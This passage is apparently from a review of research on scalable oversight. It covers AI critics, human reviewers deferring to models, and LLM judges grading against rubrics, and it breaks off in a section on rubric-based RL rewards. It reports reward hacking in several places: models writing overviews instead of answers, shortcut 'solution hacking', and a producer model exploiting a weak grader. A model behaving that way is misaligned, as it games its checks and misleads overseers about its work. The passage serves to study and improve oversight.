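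McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down 6% of "flawless" answers that severely. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

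These programs were short, and planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make naturally. McAleese and colleagues also assumed that better reviews would lead to better models, because testing this would have been expensive. They warn that a critic could introduce consistent errors into the reviewers' verdicts and so make the trained model worse.

### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most tests of oversight record only whether the verdict was right. They ask whether judges who reject a flawed answer have found its real error. A reviewer who rightly rejects the unsafe file program, but only because its variable names are confusing, might accept an equally unsafe program with clear names. If judges haven't found the real error, their success may not carry over to harder problems.

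Saunders and McAleese could check this because they knew which flaws their writers and programmers had planted. To allow similar checks in more fields, Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets of questions with long worked answers, some correct and some flawed. The datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics and programming, and one combines law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language that few people know. Most of the flawed answers come with an expert's description of the error or its location.

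The researchers asked models to decide whether an answer was flawed and, if so, to identify the error. Another model compared each explanation with the expert's. The verdict score below is the F1 score for acceptances, one of the two scores averaged to get macro-F1.

| Material to check | Best model's verdict score | Best model found the real error | Human expert's verdict score | Human expert found the real error |
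|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 0.55 | 34% |
| Answers to graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69% | not tested | not tested |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% | 0.89 | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason | not scored | 40% | not scored | 26% |

The verdict and error columns use different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how many answers were rejected for the wrong reason. Comparing the models is more informative. GPT-4o judged the science answers about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but it was worse at identifying the errors.

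The hardest cases, in the last row, are arguments that reach the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. Both models and people often overlooked the errors in these arguments. Human experts also disagreed about the errors, so some may have no single correct description.

Recchia and colleagues tested models and unaided experts, but not people given critiques. Their datasets would let other researchers measure how often assisted people reject an answer for its real error. Until someone does this, the planted-flaw studies are the better evidence on that question.

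### Beating the model without checking it

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered hard multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. The design, called sandwiching, uses a model that is better at the task than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model, and the researchers compare those answers with ones experts would accept.

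Bowman and colleagues tested people with and without a chatbot on two sets of questions, one from specialised exams and one about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. People with the chatbot scored about 10 points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The samples were small, with four people on each task answering 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues had also excluded one other person from each group who did better unaided than the model.

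The participants said they had cross-examined the chatbot and asked it for specific facts. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation than checking for some of the gain on the exam questions. Participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the chatbot's when they didn't.

Suppose someone answers 100 questions with four options each. They feel sure about 40 and get 38 of those right. Guessing on the other 60 would add about 15, for a total of 53. The model gets 65% of the questions in each group right. If the person keeps their own 40 answers and copies the model's answers to the other 60, they get 38 + 39 = 77 right, which is more than either the person or the model gets alone.

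| Model alone | Person who copies the model when unsure | Gain over the model | Model's wrong answers that the person copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 77 | 12 | 21 of 21 |
| 85 | 89 | 4 | 9 of 9 |
| 95 | 95 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

The person never catches an error on the 60 unfamiliar questions, so the false positive rate there is 100% in every row. The gain comes only from the person knowing some things that the model doesn't, and it shrinks as the model improves. With a perfect model, the person would lower the score from 100 to 98 by being certain of two wrong answers.

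The conversations fit this explanation. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, reports a larger difference in a replication, 3.6 messages against 5.8. The number of messages made no difference on the story questions, where participants had no knowledge of their own to rely on. This doesn't prove that participants used the strategy, because people may also ask more about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.

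Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time after talking to it. GPT-3.5 was right 75% of the time when asked directly, so participants would have done significantly better by copying its direct answers.

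Another group first read the model's arguments for both options, a one-turn debate. They scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's 75%. Seeing both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis this group did better on the questions the model got wrong.

In 72 conversations, the participant chose the right answer although GPT-3.5 had originally given the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant could succeed by agreeing with it. In another 40, the participant caught a contradiction, worked out the answer by questioning the model in several ways, or both. These participants did real checking, but it depended on the model being inconsistent, and they would have found no contradictions if the model had given the same wrong account every time.

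### Sixteen hours of research

The main experiment gave people more time and allowed them to look things up. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each of them 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, the participants followed the same steps:

1. They gave a probability for each option.
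2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then revised their probabilities.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools.
4. They gave their final probabilities.

The instructions described the AI's answers as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. About half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

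One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, with the explanation that *krixa* means "scream". Its guidance listed looking up each word as the first two steps, and checking the grammar and possible idioms as lower priorities. Someone who knows no Lojban can follow the first two steps with a dictionary, but questions about surgery or the law of evidence can seldom be settled by looking up one word.

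The guidance made no significant difference. Participants who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, and those without it 74%. Participants in both groups spent about 16 hours each on research, yet they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4.

A separate group of ten people, who never saw an AI answer, also averaged 73%. Recchia and colleagues did not assign them at random. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 main participants, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The researchers tried to pass on the top two scorers' methods by training GPT-4o on records of the pair's research, but this worked no better than asking GPT-4o directly.

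Guidance may even have lowered scores. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance scored 72% and those without it scored 74%, a statistically significant difference. The remaining 39 received revised instructions and could earn $15 for each right answer. They scored 75% with guidance and 74% without it. The changes may have removed this effect, or the second group may have been too small to show it.

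### Why research increased confidence in wrong answers

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after reading them, and more confident again after doing their own research. On average, this happened even when GPT-4 was wrong, despite the bonus for right answers, but their confidence rose less than when it was right.

Automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it, may have contributed. So may confirmation bias, the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants' written explanations suggest how these biases worked. One person who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another, who could not work out a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer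 AI provided".

It is reasonable for people to become somewhat more confident in an answer after looking for errors and finding none. Suppose a wrong answer contains ten claims, only one of them false, and a participant checks three at random. They will miss the false claim 70% of the time. If they were 75% sure of the answer before checking, they should then be about 81% sure. The other 30% of the time, they will find the false claim and their confidence should fall to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 57%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that participants either missed the evidence against GPT-4 or gave it too little weight.

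Poor guidance was part of the problem. For each of the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, an expert judged which of its six research questions were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer. At least one was useful in every case, but on average only 39% were, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Non-expert participants had no easy way to tell which ones were useful.

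The experiment can't show exactly how much of the effect came from seeing GPT-4's answer first. That would require assigning some people at random to do their research before seeing the answer. For some questions, easily found web pages may also have pointed to the same wrong answer.

Recchia and colleagues caution that their null results apply only to the simple methods and two-choice questions they tested. They did not test debates with several turns, and expert judges or easier questions might show less bias. The study was large enough to reliably detect a gain of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. They don't regard the results as evidence against supervising strong models in general. They recommend comparing any new method with showing people the model's own answer, because a method that works no better than that adds little.

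Real overseers may have the same bias without reading an answer first. Someone checking whether a highly capable system is safe may already expect it to pass, perhaps because it does well at everything else or because their employer hopes it will pass. Recchia and colleagues suggest that experiments could imitate this expectation by showing judges the system's answer before the oversight method begins.

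### Evidence without a verdict

Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI when the AI was stronger, and better than either alone when the person was stronger. A designer could therefore try to give people only the questions they answer better than the AI does.

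Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, was accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It repeated this 50 times, took the most common verdict and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

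The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual people on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

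The researchers then gave people different parts of the fact-checker's output. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warned that someone "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. In *Scalable Oversight* (2024), a talk about earlier work on the project, Bridgers explained that an overall gain in accuracy can hide this deference, because help may improve people's verdicts when the AI is right and worsen them when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues therefore measured the two cases separately on the 280 sentences.

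People who saw the evidence, the AI's reasoning and its verdicts were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, even though the instructions repeatedly warned that the AI's information could mislead. The gain and the loss largely cancelled out.

Showing only the search results and selected quotations worked better. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from the 61.5% without help. As in the debates about stories, software checked the quotations, so people didn't have to. They had to judge whether the page was reliable and relevant and, with no verdict to copy, decide what the evidence meant. Evidence for a wrong verdict can still be accurate, which may be why showing it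 did no harm.

Jain and colleagues also tried a one-turn debate, in which one AI report argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not. People were about as accurate as they were without help, whether the AI's original verdict was right or wrong. The two reports together were twice as long as any other form of help, and the researchers suspect that people ignored them.

When several people who could see the evidence voted on the 280 uncertain sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which may have inflated the result slightly.

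By the next round, practice had raised the accuracy of people from the same pool, working without help, from 75.1% to 82.7% on all the sentences. Showing people the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than people without help. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers would have to keep adjusting both the help and the choice of questions as people and models improve.

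## Language models grading answers against a rubric

Non-experts struggle to judge an answer partly because they have to work out what a good one would contain. An expert can do that in advance by writing a rubric, and a language model can then grade each answer against it. OpenAI used this method in HealthBench, a medical benchmark it released in 2025.

### From medical judgment to points

HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each. A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,474 of the conversations to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Those conversations had 41,180 criteria in total, with a median of 12 per conversation. About 70% of the criteria describe something a good answer should include,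 and the rest describe errors that lose points.

A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The table shows how this works for a made-up question about a sore throat. The first criterion comes from HealthBench, and the other three are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | 7 | Yes | 7 |
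| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 5 | No | 0 |
| Suggests a way to relieve the pain | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recommends taking leftover antibiotics just in case | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The score is the sum of the points counted, divided by the most that an answer could earn:

(7 + 3 − 6) / (7 + 5 + 3) = 4/15 = 27%.

An answer that met only the last criterion would score −40%. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the final step, which is to average the scores, weighting every conversation equally, and set a negative result to zero.

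The model can apply the first criterion by looking for a statement with that meaning. It doesn't have to check whether the statement is true, because a physician has already done so. But recognising paraphrases can take some background knowledge. For example, matching "Antibiotics won't help with a cold" to the criterion requires knowing that viruses cause colds.

Other criteria require the grading model to judge the medicine itself. One of HealthBench's general criteria, which apply to many conversations, requires an answer to contain no factually incorrect information. Agnoli and colleagues mention an Overview that told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the pages it cited gave that advice. If a physician had written a criterion about keeping the child awake, any careful reader could apply it, but to apply the general criterion, the model has to know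 whether the advice is sound.

### Agreement with physicians

Physicians also disagree with each other, so the usual test is whether the model agrees with them as closely as they agree among themselves. Agnoli and colleagues measured agreement on 3,000 examples using macro-F1, the score Elasky and colleagues used for debate judges. Macro-F1 was 70.7% between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, and 68.1% between physicians.

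In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed all 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave for comparisons of this kind. The physicians judged that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time, so a model that marked every criterion as met would have a macro-F1 of about 44%. They disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. But the data cover only 34 general criteria, most of which call for a value judgment, so they don't show how well a model applies the far more numerous criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

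Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. They mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer test questions might remove some of the disagreement, although ambiguity and missing context explained only about 3% of it.

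Models don't always agree with experts as much as experts agree with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, tested this on 52 of the original English cases. The agreement score was about 67% between models and physicians, compared with 72.8% among physicians. On finance tasks, *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that a rubric raised the correlation between a model's scores and experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62, but the model still graded AI systems' work too generously.

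Agreement can also depend on who wrote the answers. In *BenGER* (2026), a model marked solutions to German legal exercises. On average its marks were within 0.01 points of the mean of the human reviewers, whose marks for the same solution typically differed by 24 points. However, the correlation between the model's and humans' marks for whether the legal result was correct fell from 0.76 for solutions written by people to 0.62 for solutions written by language models. Developers who test a judge on human work may overestimate how well it will check an AI system.

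### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, names the facts that decide a case. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves the decision-maker to weigh the facts. HealthBench's antibiotics criterion is close to a rule, while the ban on incorrect information is a standard.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example of experts disagreeing over how to apply a standard. A candidate in the Thai bar examination reached an acceptable conclusion but left out the provision that decides the case. Three examiners gave the essay 1, 7 and 8 points, while three language models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro both noted the missing provision, yet they put the essay in the tier for a correct answer with acceptable or sound reasoning. The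 marking scheme did not specify whether reasoning without the decisive provision is acceptable. The models' scores would look accurate in a comparison of averages because they are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but no examiner gave a score near 5.3.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested models on a rule and a standard, using a case that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger sues the driver after a car accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both people lived in the other state. Kansas law would limit her damages for pain and suffering to $250,000, while Nebraska law would allow the full $750,000. The court has to decide which state's law applies.

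Some participants applied Wyoming's rule, which selects the state where the accident happened. The others applied South Dakota's standard, which selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both people lived.

| Who decided | Correct under the rule | Correct under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 77% (10 of 13) | 46% (22 of 48) |
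| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | about 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4.1's perfect result under the standard is weak evidence that it applied the standard, because it always chose the state where both people lived, even when the rule required the other state. Posner and Saran suggest that it may favour the law of the shared home state whatever the instruction.

GPT-4o made 21 errors, all under the standard. In 12 of them, it used where the two people lived at the time of the trial instead of at the time of the accident. The federal judges made the same mistake in 9 of their 17 wrong rulings in the same situation.

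Very few federal judges received the rule, so the difference between the judges' results under the rule and under the standard is uncertain. Posner and Saran also doubt that every unexpected answer under the standard was an error. South Dakota's standard allows a court to consider other connections, and one judge chose Kansas because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment were all there. If that reading is legitimate, the 46% partly measures disagreement with the experiment's designers. The same problem affects any error rate for a model that applies a loosely worded criterion.

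Rewriting standards as rules might not make experts agree much more often. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed somewhat more often on criteria that required a value judgment. But the wording and length of the criteria and the length of the answers together explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

### Marking with and without the right answer

A reference answer can reduce the judge's task to comparing two texts. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Human experts marked 1,200 answers from six language models as right or wrong. Five of the models then judged the same answers.

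In one question, a company leases telephones for two years from 1 April, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. The task is to work out how the lease affects the company's accounts up to 31 December. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for nine months is $7,875. A judge with the expert's answer can look for that figure. Without it, the judge may accept $3,000, the only sum paid by 31 December, unless it applies the accounting rule that spreads the payments over the lease.

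The table shows how closely three of the judges agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly: no reference | The same questions: expert's reference | Questions it had failed: no reference | The same questions: expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
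| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

Judges without a reference answer did little better than chance when grading answers to questions they had failed themselves. Giving them an expert's answer largely closed the gap with questions they had answered correctly, and a small model with that answer could grade better than GPT-4o without it. The models are old and the margins of error are wide, especially for the questions GPT-4o failed, but the pattern was the same for all five judges.

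A judge model's own answer is a poor substitute for an expert's as the reference. On questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its kappa for picking the right answer from a pair was 0.30 without a reference and 0.16 with its own answer as the reference. A wrong answer that resembles the judge's own then looks right. But experts don't have to write the references. When Krumdick and colleagues used only GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct, judges did nearly as well as with references written by experts.

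Skipping that confirmation is risky. GPT-4 had written the existing benchmark's reference answers, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or had invalid reasoning. When the researchers gave judges wrong references, the judges rejected many right answers and agreed with the experts less than they did with no reference at all. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that a false solution made models' marks much less accurate but did not destroy their ranking of the answers. A wrong reference may therefore do less harm when the marks are used to compare students than when they decide who passes.

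Being able to answer a question doesn't guarantee that a judge will grade answers to it correctly either. Yue and Vance asked one of their judges 1,500 general-knowledge questions without showing it any answers to mark. The judge had rejected correct answers more often on questions it got wrong itself. But between two thirds and four fifths of the correct answers it had rejected were to questions it got right.

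A correct reference answer can be incomplete. If it lists only "Samuel Clemens", a literal judge will reject "Mark Twain". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) counted the errors in 624 answers that a judge had marked using only the references. The judge wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore much stronger evidence than a mismatch, and a judge needs information beyond the reference to settle the mismatches.

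A judge that uses its own knowledge could fill these gaps, but it may also ignore a reference answer it is supposed to follow. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped correct references for incorrect ones and tested whether models graded by the new ones. Many models relied on their prior knowledge instead, and the usual changes to the prompt did not stop them. Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges overrule a wrong reference and reach the right verdict. The same tendency would produce a wrong verdict if the reference were right and the judge mistaken.

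### Small judges with an answer key

A very small model might be enough if it only has to compare a solution with an answer key. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Each model saw a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. The best judge, Phi-4, was right in 89.6% of 64,824 verdicts. A model with 4 billion parameters was right 87.8% of the time, while the weakest was right 43% of the time when it had to answer in a single word.

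For comparison, a judge that accepted every solution would have scored 89% on one of the eight tests, a set of school mathematics problems, because the two models that wrote the solutions were right 95% and 82% of the time.

The best judges scored 92% to 97% on mathematics but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Laddha and colleagues attribute the difference to the need for common sense. The gap is a little surprising, since a judge that has the correct option should only need to compare it with the solution's answer. The judges may also have been assessing the solution's reasoning.

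Letting judges reason before giving a verdict helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On WinoGrande, which tests the ability to tell who or what a pronoun refers to, reasoning first improved one judge from 71% to 95%. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges tested with both methods did better with an immediate verdict. Comparing two numbers takes little reasoning, and a longer analysis creates more chances to change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

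### Judges that make the same mistakes

As with juries for debates, adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the mistakes of three language models, which reasoned before giving a verdict, with those of two decision models, which returned only a probability for each permitted verdict, without writing any text. The decision models were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Jev marked the whole test for about six cents. The language models, all from their makers' cheaper ranges, cost between 29 and 325 times as much.

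The test used 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human verdicts. On the HealthBench pairs, Jev agreed with the physicians 77.1% of the time, and the language models agreed with them between 70.4% and 79.6% of the time. In most comparisons across the benchmarks, the decision models were not significantly less accurate than the language models.

The two kinds of judge also made many of the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 wrong verdicts in which Jev had been most confident, on criteria with several levels. The three language models had given the same wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these cases (96.0%), compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these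 errors.

Some of the errors may be on pairs where the correct verdict is disputed. Several people had marked 72 of Jev's 84 pairs, and they disagreed about 62 of those 72. But the models also shared errors on pairs where the human markers all agreed.

Gaps in the rubric may be another cause. On essays by learners of English, human markers put 36.3% of their ratings in the two highest levels, while Jev and the three language models put at most 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human markers followed conventions missing from the written criteria, such as how good a learner's grammar must be to count as "native-like". They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it doesn't fit how the Decider performed. The Decider was given the same criteria, yet its best version matched the human ratings about as often as the human markers matched each other.

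A cascade combines two judges by accepting the cheap judge's high-confidence verdicts and sending the other cases to a more expensive judge. It is more accurate than the expensive judge only if the cheap one gives correct, high-confidence verdicts in cases the expensive one would get wrong. With Jev as the cheap judge, such cases were rare. With the three cheaper language models as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the human verdicts to choose the confidence cut-off. Cascades saved money, often more than half the cost of the best language model.

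Voting did not help much either. No typical jury in this experiment was significantly more accurate than its best member, and Laddha and colleagues' juries of small models gained 0.06 points. Errors that judges share matter even more when rubric scores become a training reward, because a model that learns to exploit one judge's error may also receive undeserved high scores from the others.

### Right answers by the wrong method

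An answer can match the key even though the solution avoids the skill the question is meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls this solution hacking. A model may work out a few cases, spot a pattern and state it as a general formula without proving it. Or it may guess an answer (one model wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed") and check that it satisfies one of the conditions, without ruling out other answers.

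A judge that checks each step of a solution can miss an omitted step, because every calculation shown may be correct. Detecting the omission depends on knowing what the question required.

Ren and colleagues report that shortcuts become more common as problems get harder. They found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to ordinary mathematics problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers from the leading models they tested came from shortcuts.

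These rates come from language models acting as judges, and experts often disagreed with those judges. Specialists in mathematics, physics and chemistry labelled 300 solutions and found shortcuts in 35.2% of them. The panel of judges flagged 32.4% of the solutions but found only 61.2% of the cases the experts had identified, so about a third of its flags were on solutions the experts considered sound. The panel found 76% of the experts' cases in mathematics and only 44% in chemistry. Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed cases, but the false alarms make that doubtful.

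The experts' labels can be disputed. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until it found six consecutive primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a whole number has only one set of prime factors, so the match proves the answer is right. Whether the solution deserves credit depends on the purpose of the question, which a grader can't learn from the answer key or by checking the steps.

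Ren and colleagues also told a model to avoid shortcuts and allowed it to decline a problem it could not solve properly. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the share of right answers fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the model declined 27.3% of the problems. The share of right answers that the judges considered free of shortcuts fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. A little over half of the drop in right answers therefore came from answers that used shortcuts, and the rest came from solutions that the judges considered sound.

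## Training a model against a rubric grader

HealthBench uses rubrics to measure models. During 2025, developers also began to train models with rubrics, using an answer's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The grader, the model that applies the rubric, then influences how the producer writes. If the grader misreads a criterion, or the rubric omits an important one, the producer can learn bad habits.

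### Why rubrics became rewards

Reinforcement learning had worked well in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final answer with a key or run tests. Medical advice has no answer key. Developers could train a reward model on human choices between pairs of answers, so that it learns to predict which answer people prefer. But Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that reward models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to pick up on surface features such as length and formatting. People can read a rubric and see what it rewards. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, say the main motives for using rubrics include readability, control and the chance to revise the criteria as the model improves.

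Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions, and did the same with science questions. Other language models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric awards 5 points for applying the formula and 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents.

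Compared with a model rewarded with a plain mark from 1 to 10, given without a rubric, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench gain calls for some caution because GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and marked the test, but a lenient grader can't explain the gain on multiple-choice questions.

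*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method for training models to follow instructions. A large model wrote yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 user requests and scored answers against them. A program could also check questions about countable things, such as the number of commas. The trained model improved on all five benchmarks. Every other source of feedback tested, including two reward models, lowered the score on at least one benchmark.

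One request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0, although the checking program passed both.

The researchers also saw an early sign of reward hacking when some models began to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added to every checklist a requirement to address the request directly.

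### How a rubric becomes a reward

The formula that Mahmoud and colleagues give allows for both positive and negative criteria. Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, and let gₖ be 1 if the grader decides that the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. The reward is

R = [ Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|,

where Σ₊ adds up the criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ those with negative weights. An answer earns points for doing what the positive criteria describe and for avoiding what the negative ones describe, and the result always lies between 0 and 1.

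Suppose a rubric has three criteria, worth 5, 3 and 2 points. A short, correct answer meets only the first. A long answer meets all three but contains a falsehood that no criterion covers. The table shows the reward for each answer, first under this rubric and then with a fourth criterion that subtracts 8 points for containing a falsehood.

| | Short, correct answer | Long answer with a falsehood |
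|---|---|---|
| Three positive criteria | 5/10 = 0.50 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Criterion of −8 added, grader spots the falsehood | 13/18 = 0.72 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| Criterion of −8 added, grader misses the falsehood | 13/18 = 0.72 | 18/18 = 1.00 |

The usual training method scores a group of answers to each question, often 16. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. If the group contained only these two answers, training with the first rubric would push the model toward the long one, while training with the second would push it toward the short one if the grader spotted the falsehood.

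HealthBench's own formula would give the two answers 50% and 20% with the added criterion. Either formula would have the same effect on training, because for any one question they differ only by a constant offset and a scale factor, which cancel when the method compares answers within the group.

The grader doesn't have to spot every falsehood. The long answer earns 5 more points than the short one from the positive criteria, so a penalty of 8 outweighs that lead on average if the grader applies it more than 5/8 (62.5%) of the time. If the grader also wrongly flags falsehoods in correct answers, it has to spot real ones more often than that.

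### What a model learns from a weak grader

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in four separate runs, using a weak grader and a strong grader in each of two fields, medicine and science. All four runs used the same settings and automatically written rubrics. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, regraded answers during training but did not affect the rewards. Before training, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of verdicts in medicine and 76% in science. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both.

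Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the model answer 300 test questions and identified the criteria that the grader credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these new credits, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected. If the new credits were worth 100 points and all three members rejected credits worth 39 points, the share would be 39%.

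| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

In the panel's view, about two thirds of the new credits the weak grader was giving by the end of the medical run were for things missing from the model's answers. This share rose similarly for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The measure is conservative, since a credit that only two panel members reject doesn't count against the grader.

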